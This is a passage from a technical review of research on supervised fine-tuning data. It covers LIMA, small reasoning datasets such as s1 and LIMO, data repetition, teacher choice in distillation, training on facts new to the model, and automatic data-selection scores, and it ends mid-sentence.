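We would expect the quantity result if the remaining faults came from the source. The other two results are harder to interpret. The quality filter also removed short answers, so it probably taught the model to write longer ones, which LLM judges tend to score higher. Stack Exchange also differs from wikiHow in many ways other than the variety of its prompts, as the paper acknowledges.

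### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues used these results to argue for what they called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for post-training, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They inferred from this hypothesis that a rather small set of examples can sufficiently tune a pretrained model. They didn't define "sufficiently", and much of the later dispute is about what it means.

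Another experiment in *LIMA* is perhaps better evidence for the hypothesis than the main comparison. The 1,000 demonstrations were all single-turn, and when the researchers held live conversations with the model, it failed in 15 of 42 turns. After they added 30 dialogues and trained again from the pretrained model, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues can teach a model little about the subjects people discuss, but they can show it that a reply should take earlier turns into account.

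*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists three kinds of argument for the hypothesis. Some researchers point to how few examples a model needs, some to how few of its parameters have to change, and others, including Lin and colleagues, to what well-designed prompts can do without training. These claims are separate because a task might need only a small change to the parameters and still take many examples to learn.

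The evaluation of LIMA was also narrow. It included no benchmark with checkable answers, and members of the team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. Separate groups wrote the training and test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge significant contact between the groups and shared assumptions visible in the data. LIMA responded safely to 80% of the 30 safety prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Whether that is enough tuning depends on the model's use, since one unsafe answer in five might be tolerable in a research prototype but would be unacceptable in a public product. Zhou and colleagues say that LIMA is less robust than commercial models.

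Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested what chat comparisons can miss by training one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's demonstrations and another on 1,000 math problems from GSM8K's training set. The LIMA-trained copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the math-trained copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged their answers on the same task, using the prompt from *LIMA*, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answers in 84.4% of cases and the math-trained copy's in 0.24%.

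These figures imply that the judge, GPT-4o, often preferred wrong answers to right ones. The math-trained model must have been right and the other model wrong on at least 32% of the problems. Even if every verdict for the math-trained model, every tie and every unreported verdict fell on those problems, GPT-4o still chose a wrong answer over a right one on at least 16% of the test. Anyone relying on such verdicts would have concluded that LIMA's 1,000 examples prepared a model better for mathematics.

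Both sets contained 1,000 examples, so this experiment concerns their content. For size, Raghavendra and colleagues trained models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on between 100 and 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

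If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6, taking a model from 40% to 63%. A second tenfold increase would take it to 100%, so the law can only hold over a limited range. Within the range they tested, accuracy kept improving beyond 1,000 examples.

They also used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 training examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full training set (7,500 examples for GSM8K). In the paper, the total number of mistakes correlates more closely with reasoning mistakes ($r^2$ of 0.98 in mathematics) than with formatting mistakes (0.93), but the difference is small and each correlation is based on only four versions of the model.

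The authors call the hypothesis at best an oversimplification. That criticism is fair to the corollary about small sets, at least for mathematics. It is less clearly fair to the claim about where abilities come from, because a score can rise when training teaches a new skill or when it makes an existing one more reliable. For example, the authors wrote questions about 100 news events from after the model's knowledge cutoff. The pretrained Llama 3 8B answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After training on multi-step questions that supplied no facts about those events, it answered 32% correctly. The extra correct answers must have come from better use of whatever the model could already recall or guess.

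*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* tries to make the hypothesis testable by measuring how long a program must be to reach a given performance on a task with the help of a given model. If a short program is enough, the model already contains most of what the task requires. In experiments with SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, the post-trained versions needed much shorter programs to reach the same strong performance. On this account, the ability was present after pretraining, and post-training made it much easier to access. This supports part of the hypothesis but doesn't guarantee that a thousand demonstrations are enough.

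### A thousand reasoning demonstrations

Two projects in early 2025 suggested that small sets could work for mathematical reasoning, where they had looked unpromising. Each project trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model Alibaba had already post-trained, on about a thousand long worked solutions.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models write a solution to each. Removing failed requests and badly formatted items left 51,581 questions. They then discarded every question that either of two Qwen models could answer, which left 24,496. For the final set of 1,000, they took 384 questions directly from sources they trusted and chose the rest by repeatedly picking a subject at random and drawing a question from it, favouring questions with long solutions. They did not require the solutions to be right,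 and their grader marked only 53.6% of the final set as correct.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) filtered more heavily in *LIMO*. They started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small math model solved within a few attempts, then those that much stronger reasoning models solved too often. They balanced the rest by topic, which left 817. For each problem, they collected solutions from people and several models, including DeepSeek-R1, and kept only those with correct final answers. They then selected for clear structure, explanation of the difficult steps and frequent checking.

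The table shows the scores from both papers, along with each paper's own measurement of the untrained Qwen model. AIME 2024 is a 30-problem contest for strong high-school students, MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Paper | Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | None | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
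| | Random sample of the pool | 1,000 | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| | Selected set | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| | Whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |
| Ye and colleagues | None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% |
| | Selected set | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% |
| | OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | 42.9% |
| | NuminaMath sample | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | 25.8% |

The two papers report AIME scores ten points apart for the same starting model. Muennighoff and colleagues generated one answer per problem, choosing the most probable token at each step, while Ye and colleagues averaged the scores of 16 random samples. The table therefore doesn't show that LIMO's set is better than s1's.

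In *s1*, training on the selected 1,000 examples worked about as well as training on the whole pool of 59,000, and took 7 GPU-hours instead of 394. The two models' AIME scores differed by one problem out of 30, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 in favour of the large one. The experiment is a good argument for using the small set to save compute, but it is too imprecise to rule out a useful gain from the other 58,000 examples. Those examples also include questions that the filters rejected as too easy, so the experiment doesn't show how well training on 59,000 hard questions would work.

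Part of s1's published performance comes from budget forcing, a technique unrelated to the training data. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the stop marker and inserts "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work. Budget forcing raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%.

Other models trained on larger sets scored higher than s1. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a DeepSeek model, also trained with SFT alone, that used 800,000 examples and scored 72.6% on AIME. They leave open whether 1,000 examples could match it. Bespoke-32B, trained on 17,000 examples, scored 63.3%. Both models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, while s1 was trained on Gemini's, so the number of examples may not explain the whole difference.

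In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) scaled reasoning demonstrations to over a million, far more than the two small projects used. Ye and colleagues compared LIMO's set with an earlier OpenThoughts release of 114,000 examples. That release also uses DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but covers science, coding and puzzles as well as mathematics. Ye and colleagues attribute its lower scores to unfocused problem selection.

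Another possible explanation is that some of the model's failures came from the way it presented or finished its answers. Training on OpenThoughts-114k tripled the AIME score but barely moved the score on the easier MATH500, and on a set of elementary problems in Chinese the score fell from 56.7% to 39.0%. A model that solves half of the AIME problems can probably do the mathematics in elementary ones. If presentation did cause some of the failures, the run is a poor measure of what a model can learn from the larger set.

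NuminaMath is a clearer case of a large set harming the model. Training on its worked solutions left the model's scores well below where they started on every benchmark in the table, as one would expect if SFT replaced the model's way of solving problems with a worse one.

A smaller experiment in *LIMO* raises doubts about how much of its gain required the elaborate selection. Ye and colleagues took 500 random problems from past AIME contests, had DeepSeek-R1 solve them and trained the same Qwen model on the solutions. It scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, within six points of the model trained on the 817 carefully chosen problems. Training on 500 easy competition problems instead gave a score about 16 points lower, still roughly twice the original model's. Most of the improvement seems to have come from training on a few hundred long solutions by a strong reasoner. Using harder problems seems to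 have added a good deal, and the rest of the selection less. The past AIME problems closely resemble the test, though, and may have helped for that reason.

### Repetition against new examples

Developers who use small sets usually train on them many times. LIMA and LIMO both used 15 epochs and s1 used 5. Unless the experimenter controls for repetition, a difference in results between a small set and a large one can therefore be partly due to training on repeated rather than fresh examples.

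In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained three pretrained models on long reasoning demonstrations from Olmo 3's post-training data. They held the number of parameter updates at 51,200, with one example per update, so a run could use 51,200 examples once each or 400 examples 128 times each. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

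| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Repetition helped all three models a great deal at first. The researchers had tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, on the single-epoch run, so that choice did not favour repetition. Gains levelled off once a model could predict nearly every token of its training examples. After that, Olmo3-7B held steady and the two Qwen models got worse. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using this near-complete memorisation as the signal to stop adding epochs, and say the reason for repetition's advantage is still unknown.

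Much of the advantage may come from the model learning to finish its responses. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its responses within the limit of 30,000 tokens after one epoch, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. Unfinished responses give no final answer, so if all of them count as wrong, about 72% of the finished responses were correct after one epoch (17.2/24) and about 44% after 32 (38.8/89). This drop doesn't show that repetition made the reasoning worse, because the responses finished after one epoch were probably on easier problems. The higher completion rate could account for the whole gain in accuracy.

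If so, the result is about format, but this format took longer to learn than those in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, where performance levelled off after 100 examples. A likely reason is that a single token among thousands marks the end of a response, so it makes up a tiny part of the SFT loss, and a model can fit the rest quite well before it learns when to stop.

New examples can still help if they come from a strong enough source. In a second experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on math solutions from Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose from 26.1% with 400 examples to 35.5% with 1,600. When the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the solutions, the same increase in examples raised accuracy only from 20.6% to 20.8%. The main experiment therefore bears on how to use a fixed number of updates, and a developer who has the resources for both should want many good examples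 and several passes through them.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) is more cautious about repetition. In one experiment, two 8B models were trained on 10,000 or 15,000 examples for one, two or four epochs using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Adding new examples lowered the loss on held-out data, but training for more epochs did not. This need not contradict Kopiczko and colleagues, who saw held-out loss rise with repetition even as accuracy on reasoning problems improved. *LIMA* had already reported a similar mismatch for chat.

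The two papers differ more seriously on side effects. Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating 200 examples lowered MMLU scores less than training once on a larger set with the same number of updates. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* instead measured instruction following with IFEval, and scores fell with additional epochs in about half of the cases. In the worst case, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on customer-support data, the score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Kopiczko and colleagues scored MMLU from the probabilities the model assigned to the listed answers, so their test could easily miss a decline in instruction following. Anyone who repeats a small set many times has reason to test instruction following separately.

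### When a small set is enough

*LIMO* contains the most direct test of how much the results depend on the model being trained. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but the older model's pretraining data was weaker in mathematics and code. The older model scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, against 57.1% for the newer one, and 60.4% on MATH500, against 94.8%. The models also differ in their earlier post-training, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the 817 examples did not contain the mathematics that the newer model used to solve the problems.

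A small set is most likely to be enough when the model can already do the task in some form and the examples only need to show it what form to use. The thirty dialogues added to LIMA showed the model how to take account of earlier turns in its replies. The reasoning sets probably taught a model that had already learned a lot of mathematics to work at length and check its results. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, the better base models stayed ahead at every amount of data, and larger models gained more from additional examples. A strong base model therefore makes a small set more useful, but it can still benefit from a larger one.

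Developers can seldom tell in advance how much of a skill a model already has, but they can train on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples and plot accuracy on the task itself, as Raghavendra and colleagues did, with enough epochs at each size for the model to learn the format. If the curve is flat by 1,000, more examples of the same kind will probably add little. If it is still rising, the set is too small, even if a judge rates the answers highly.

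## Experiments on the content and source of demonstrations

When more examples of the same kind stop helping, a developer can still try to write better ones. To learn what makes a demonstration better, researchers hold the number of examples roughly fixed and vary the correctness of a demonstration's reasoning, the strength of the model that wrote it, its initial probability under the model being trained, or whether it states facts that are new to that model. Most of this work uses math problems and short factual questions, whose answers a program can check.

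### Copying a stronger chatbot

In early 2023, many developers trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, and several claimed near parity with ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to 13 billion parameters. The main dataset consisted largely of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

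The models had learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA used a list 13% of the time before training and 81% after training on the most data. ChatGPT itself, when sampled a second time, used a list 83% of the time. Factual accuracy did not follow the same pattern. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

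| Model | No imitation data | Broad conversations | 6,000 short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The test counts only exact matches, so some of the drop after training on conversations may come from chatty answers rather than lost knowledge. The gain in the last column probably comes from the models learning to give what they already knew as a short answer. It is unlikely to be new knowledge, since the 6,000 training questions can't cover much of the material on the test.

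Gudibande and colleagues concluded that improving the base model helps more than adding imitation data. The small reasoning datasets of 2025 are also imitation data, but they relied on a base model already strong in mathematics.

### Wrong answers and scrambled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined which parts of a long worked solution a model learns from. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, solve math problems and took 4,618 solutions with correct final answers. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these solutions and, in separate runs, on damaged copies of them. Another run used the same number of solutions with wrong final answers. The scores are averages over four math benchmarks.

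| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Correct solutions, 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| Correct solutions, all digits randomised | 2.7% |
| Correct solutions without words such as "wait" | 63.0% |
| Correct solutions, all steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Correct solutions, all reasoning steps deleted and only the final write-up left | 49.5% |

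The solutions with wrong answers produced two-thirds of the gain that correct ones did. The remaining difference of 3.2 points is an imprecise estimate of the harm done by errors, because 2.5 of those points come from three problems on AIME 2024. The comparison may also understate that harm. The wrong solutions came from QwQ's failed attempts, so the problems were probably harder, and experiments in *LIMO* suggest that harder problems make better training data. A solution with a wrong answer can also contain many correct steps before an error near the end.

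The digit experiment is cleaner because the problems stay the same, and most of the result can be explained by SFT fitting the digit frequencies in its data. If 70% of digits are replaced with random draws from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% left intact and 7% by chance), while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time, so the model still ranks the right digit first. If all digits are random, each appears 10% of the time and the right one is no more common than the rest. This simplifies the real case, where the earlier digits in the solution are also corrupt, but it fits the collapse from 62.0% to 2.7%. The tolerance applies only to random errors, since SFT would still copy a mistake that the teacher made every time.

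Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. Heavy damage to the structure removed the whole benefit. But when they shuffled, deleted or inserted only a third of the steps, scores were between 62.3% and 63.7%, about the same as with wrong answers. Structural damage was clearly worse than wrong answers only when more of the steps were altered, and nobody can say how many shuffled steps are equivalent to one wrong answer.

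The result of one intermediate run resembles that of the ChatGPT imitations. After training on solutions with 67% of the steps deleted, the model used reasoning words such as "wait" about 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but its average score fell below its starting level, to 53.5%.

### When the stronger teacher is worse

Developers often use a large model (the teacher) to write demonstrations for a smaller one (the student), a practice known as distillation. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested whether a stronger teacher always helps. They trained ten students on solutions to the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, and averaged their scores over five math benchmarks. One comparison set long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview against short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Another set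 a teacher with 72 billion parameters against one with 3 billion. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 students:

| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

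Long solutions hurt the small students and helped the large ones. Teacher size had a weaker effect. The small teacher was better only for the 0.5B student (by 3.5 points), the 1.5B student (0.8) and a 1B Llama model (1.9). Two of the five benchmarks have 40 problems or fewer, so a couple of problems could account for the 1.5B student's 0.8-point gain.

Li, Yue and colleagues conjecture that small students know too little mathematics to follow a strong teacher. In support, they report that a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics showed a much smaller penalty for long solutions than the general model of the same size. They also found that mixing long and short solutions can work better than using either kind alone. The 3B student scored 45.9 with one long solution to every four short ones.

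*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) reruns these comparisons and adds each student's score before training, which the original analysis had left out. In most cases, training had made the student worse. For those students, the table ranks teachers by how much they lowered the score, and not training would have been best. The original experiment also kept only problems that both teachers had solved. That isolates the style of the solutions, but it removes the stronger teacher's main practical advantage, its ability to solve more problems.

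Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and used each teacher's solutions to all the problems it solved. Training now usually helped. Of the 11 tasks where it helped consistently, 8 showed some sign that the smallest students learned better from the smaller teacher (14B against 72B). A comparison of long and short solutions showed some sign of a corresponding effect on 2 of 10 tasks. When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did as well or better, mainly because it supplied more correct examples.

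They conclude that the problem is real but doesn't consistently dominate. The effect's appearance in eight of 11 tasks seems at odds with that conclusion, but most of the results are single runs on small test sets. When they repeated four tasks with three random seeds each, no preference for weaker teachers persisted.

A larger experiment suggests that a teacher's strength is the wrong thing to measure. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 reasoning models each solve the same 5,000 math problems, trained five pretrained students on each teacher's solutions, and averaged the results over three runs. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 91.1 on the benchmarks, and the Qwen-2.5-7B student trained on its solutions scored 47.3. Qwen-3-8B scored 82.5, but the same student scored 52.0 when trained on its solutions.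 Across all 11 teachers, the teacher's score and this student's score were almost uncorrelated (the rank correlation works out to about 0.05).

Larger students are affected too. Qwen-3-14B, the strongest of the five, reached 76.8 with a 4B teacher but only 66.7 with GPT-OSS-120B, although the two teachers' own scores were nearly equal. Yang and colleagues suggest that students find it harder to learn from the reasoning of an unrelated model family. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for a different method, in which the teacher scores the student's own responses token by token. The strongest teacher tested was the least effective.

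### Choosing the response that fits the model

If the same solution can help one student and not another, a developer could choose solutions to suit the particular model. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, propose a procedure for this called GRAPE. The developer first collects several responses to each prompt from different models and, where possible, discards those with wrong answers. The model to be trained then assigns each remaining response a probability given the prompt. The developer keeps the most probable response to each prompt and runs ordinary SFT on the result. The prompts don't change, unlike in methods that score and rank a whole pool of examples.

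Averaging a response's log-probability over its tokens avoids penalizing responses for their length. A response of 50 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each has a total log-probability of −17.8, while one of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has −21.1. Ranking by the total would pick the short response, even though the model assigns a higher probability to each token of the long one.

In a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues used about 80,000 coding, math and logic prompts, with extra responses from six models, and filtered the responses by their final answers. The table shows average scores on coding and math benchmarks.

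| Trained model | Original responses | Llama 3.1 405B's responses | Three times as many, chosen at random | Most probable responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

None of these baselines draws the same number of responses at random from the same pool. A second experiment included that baseline, using 350,000 prompts from the open post-training data of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. Choosing the most probable response instead of a random one raised the average score by 3.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.9 for Mistral-7B and 2.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. That average counts AlpacaEval 2 twice, once with and once without the length correction, which gives extra weight to an LLM judge's ratings. But scores on MATH, which needs no judge, also rose by at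 least 4 points for all three models.

The method stops working at its limit, where a model trains on its own responses. If those responses are unfiltered, the average SFT gradient is exactly zero, because the data already have the proportions that the model predicts. Any change then comes from chance or from filtering. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar case. They fine-tuned a model, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. Mistral-7B scored 18.2% on MATH after training on solutions from Llama 3.1 70B and 15.9% after training on solutions from its own fine-tuned version. They attribute the lower score to a loss of variety.

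Choosing by probability can also reinforce a mistake. If a model usually forgets to add 32, a response that answers the oven question with 324 °F may well be more probable than one with the correct 356 °F. The procedure would then select the wrong response and strengthen the habit, so the answers need to be checked first. Even among correct responses, the method adds little if every candidate solves the problem the way the model already does.

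Yang and colleagues found direct evidence that the solutions most probable under the student model aren't always the best for training it. They measured the student's SFT loss on each teacher's solutions before training, which they call surprisal. Magistral-Small's solutions had the lowest surprisal for Qwen-2.5-7B, at 0.55, and the student scored 47.6 after training on them. It scored 52.0 after training on Qwen-3-8B's solutions, which had a surprisal of 0.65, and 42.7 after training on GPT-OSS-20B's, which had the highest surprisal in that comparison, at 1.36.

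They propose a different measure, the Rank-Surprisal Ratio:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \text{rank}(t_k)}{\sum_k -\log \pi_\theta(t_k \mid x, t_{<k})}$$

The rank of a token $t_k$ is its position when the student orders all next tokens by probability. A lower ratio of rank to surprisal is better. A token with a probability of 0.9 has rank 1 and a surprisal of 0.105, so its ratio is about 9.5. A token with a probability of 0.1 that is still the student's second choice has a ratio of 2/2.30, or 0.87. One with a probability of 0.01 and rank 20 has a ratio of 4.3. The measure therefore favours solutions whose tokens have a low probability but still rank near the top of the student's choices.

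Across the five students, the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with scores after training. That is a strong result for mathematics, though with only 11 teachers per student, it is mostly evidence about which teacher to use. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for GRAPE, whose candidates all came from other models and so were rarely close to what the student would have written.

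### Facts the model does not know

Unfamiliar reasoning may be hard to learn from, but researchers had long suspected that unfamiliar facts teach a model to make unfounded claims. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled test of this, using Google's pretrained model PaLM 2-S and questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

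The researchers first had to test which questions the model could already answer correctly. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples and collected 17 answers per prompt, one by always choosing the most probable token (greedy decoding) and 16 by random sampling. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and 36% of the facts were in this group. They divided the rest by whether the greedy answer was right under all ten prompts, some of them or none.

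They then trained the model on sets of equal size, some mixed and some with facts from a single class. They stopped training either when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, or after 50 epochs, by which point the model had memorised the whole set. No test question appeared in training, so the model could answer only from what it had learned in pretraining.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 epochs | Best-known facts, early stop | Best-known facts, 50 epochs |
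|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right under all prompts | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Right under some prompts | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only when sampling | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, the model got wrong 44% of the questions it had previously answered correctly under every prompt. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions absent from training. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could lead to errors about who founded a company.

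The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so the harm came late in training. In the mixed sets, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference if training stopped early. This complicates Kopiczko and colleagues' advice to repeat a small set until the model has nearly memorised it, because if the set contains unknown facts, the harm is greatest at that point.

The best facts to train on were those the model got right only some of the time. Training on facts it always got right left it less accurate on the uncertain ones, which suggests that training can make uncertain knowledge more reliable if the examples include some of those uncertain facts.

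Gekhman and colleagues also took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all questions correctly, down from 43%, and 22% incorrectly, down from 57%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Accuracy on the answered questions didn't fall with longer training.

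The experiment used one model and answers of a few words. In a long response, some claims may be familiar and others not, and checking each one 170 times would take a lot of compute. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) extends the work by separating types of knowledge and tasks that earlier studies had mixed. It also cites evidence that after a model learns a new fact, the names in the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which may explain the hallucinations. For example, a model that has just learned that an obscure township is in Hubbard County may start to produce "Hubbard County" elsewhere.

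Theory from 2026 addresses how many demonstrations an unfamiliar idea needs. In *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat SFT as Bayesian updating among competing concepts. If pretraining favours a rival concept over the right one, the number of examples that guarantees learning rises by

$$\frac{8B}{\epsilon}$$

where $B$ is the logarithm of how many times more support the rival has, and $\epsilon$ is the average evidence per example against the closest rival. If the rival has 100 times the support, $B$ is 4.6, and with $\epsilon$ at 0.1 the guarantee requires about 370 extra examples. The real number may be much lower, since this is an upper bound for an idealised learner. The analysis also covers only the concept being taught, so it can't predict the damage to other facts that Gekhman and colleagues measured.

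### What to check before training

The easiest check is to run the model on the task before training it. If it already does well, demonstrations from a stronger model may make it worse, and a developer without that baseline would not notice.

When demonstrations state facts, the writer can check whether the model already knows them by sampling its answers to the same questions. Suppose a company writes examples about the warranty on its products, and the model never gives the right period. The writer could drop those examples, have the response admit that it doesn't know, or put the warranty terms in the prompt so the response can draw on them. The experiments above support the first two options but didn't test the third. If some unfamiliar facts have to stay, training should stop as soon as accuracy on other factual questions begins to fall.

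For reasoning, it is worth having a program check the final answers where it can, but the writer also needs to read some solutions in full. A solution with a wrong number can still be useful, whereas training on correct solutions with the working removed left the model worse than before. Mistakes that recur across solutions deserve more attention than isolated slips.

The best way to choose a teacher is to test several. A developer can have each candidate solve the same few hundred problems, train a copy of the student on each set of solutions, and compare the copies with one another and with the untrained student on questions with checkable answers. Human raters are a poor substitute for such questions, since the crowd workers who compared the imitation models with ChatGPT largely missed the imitation models' factual errors.

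## Comparisons of automatic selection with random sampling

A small team can read a few hundred demonstrations, or curate a thousand by hand as Zhou and colleagues did for LIMA, but public collections contain millions. Researchers have therefore proposed many automatic selection methods, which score every example in a pool and keep the highest-scoring ones. Papers that introduce these methods often report that a model trained on 5 or 10% of a pool beats one trained on all of it. But a model trained on a random sample of the same size may also beat the one trained on the full pool, and drawing a random sample takes almost no effort.

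### How the methods score examples

AlpaGasus (2023) uses an LLM judge to select training examples. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) describes the procedure as follows. GPT-3.5 grades each example from 1 to 5, and the developer keeps those with the highest grades. Because GPT-3.5 grades each example separately, a hundred near-identical temperature conversions could all get top grades.

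DEITA is designed to avoid such repetition. It scores each example with two small models trained to imitate a stronger model's ratings, one for prompt complexity and one for response quality. It then goes through the examples from the highest combined score to the lowest and adds each one only if it isn't too similar to those already chosen. It measures similarity by comparing the directions of the examples' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content.

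Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) needs no outside judge. The developer groups the pool's prompts into clusters, trains the model briefly on about a thousand examples drawn from all of them, and uses that model to score the whole pool. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, give the score as a ratio of two losses:

$$\text{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

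The numerator of the IFD is the ordinary SFT loss on the response, and the denominator is the loss on the same response without the prompt. Suppose response B to the oven question, "356.", has two tokens. With the prompt, the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, so the loss is 0.40. Without the prompt, the number is hard to predict. The probabilities are 0.001 and 0.5, the loss is 3.80, and the IFD is 0.40/3.80, or 0.11. Response D, which tells the user to check the manual, would suit many questions. If its loss is 2.0 without the prompt and 1.8 with it, its IFD is 0.90.

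The method keeps examples with high scores, so it would choose the evasive answer over the correct one. A high IFD means the prompt did little to make the response predictable, which can happen because the request is hard or because the response ignores it.

Papers also define the score differently. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) uses a ratio of perplexities instead of losses, where perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. The two versions can rank the difficulty of examples differently. If the prompt lowers one response's loss from 3.0 to 2.0 and another's from 1.0 to 0.4, the ratios of losses are 0.67 and 0.40, but the ratios of perplexities are 0.37 and 0.55.

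LESS and RDS both start from a few examples of the task the developer cares about. LESS estimates whether training on a candidate $x$ would also lower the loss on the target examples $v$. It trains the model briefly on part of the pool, saves several versions along the way, and computes

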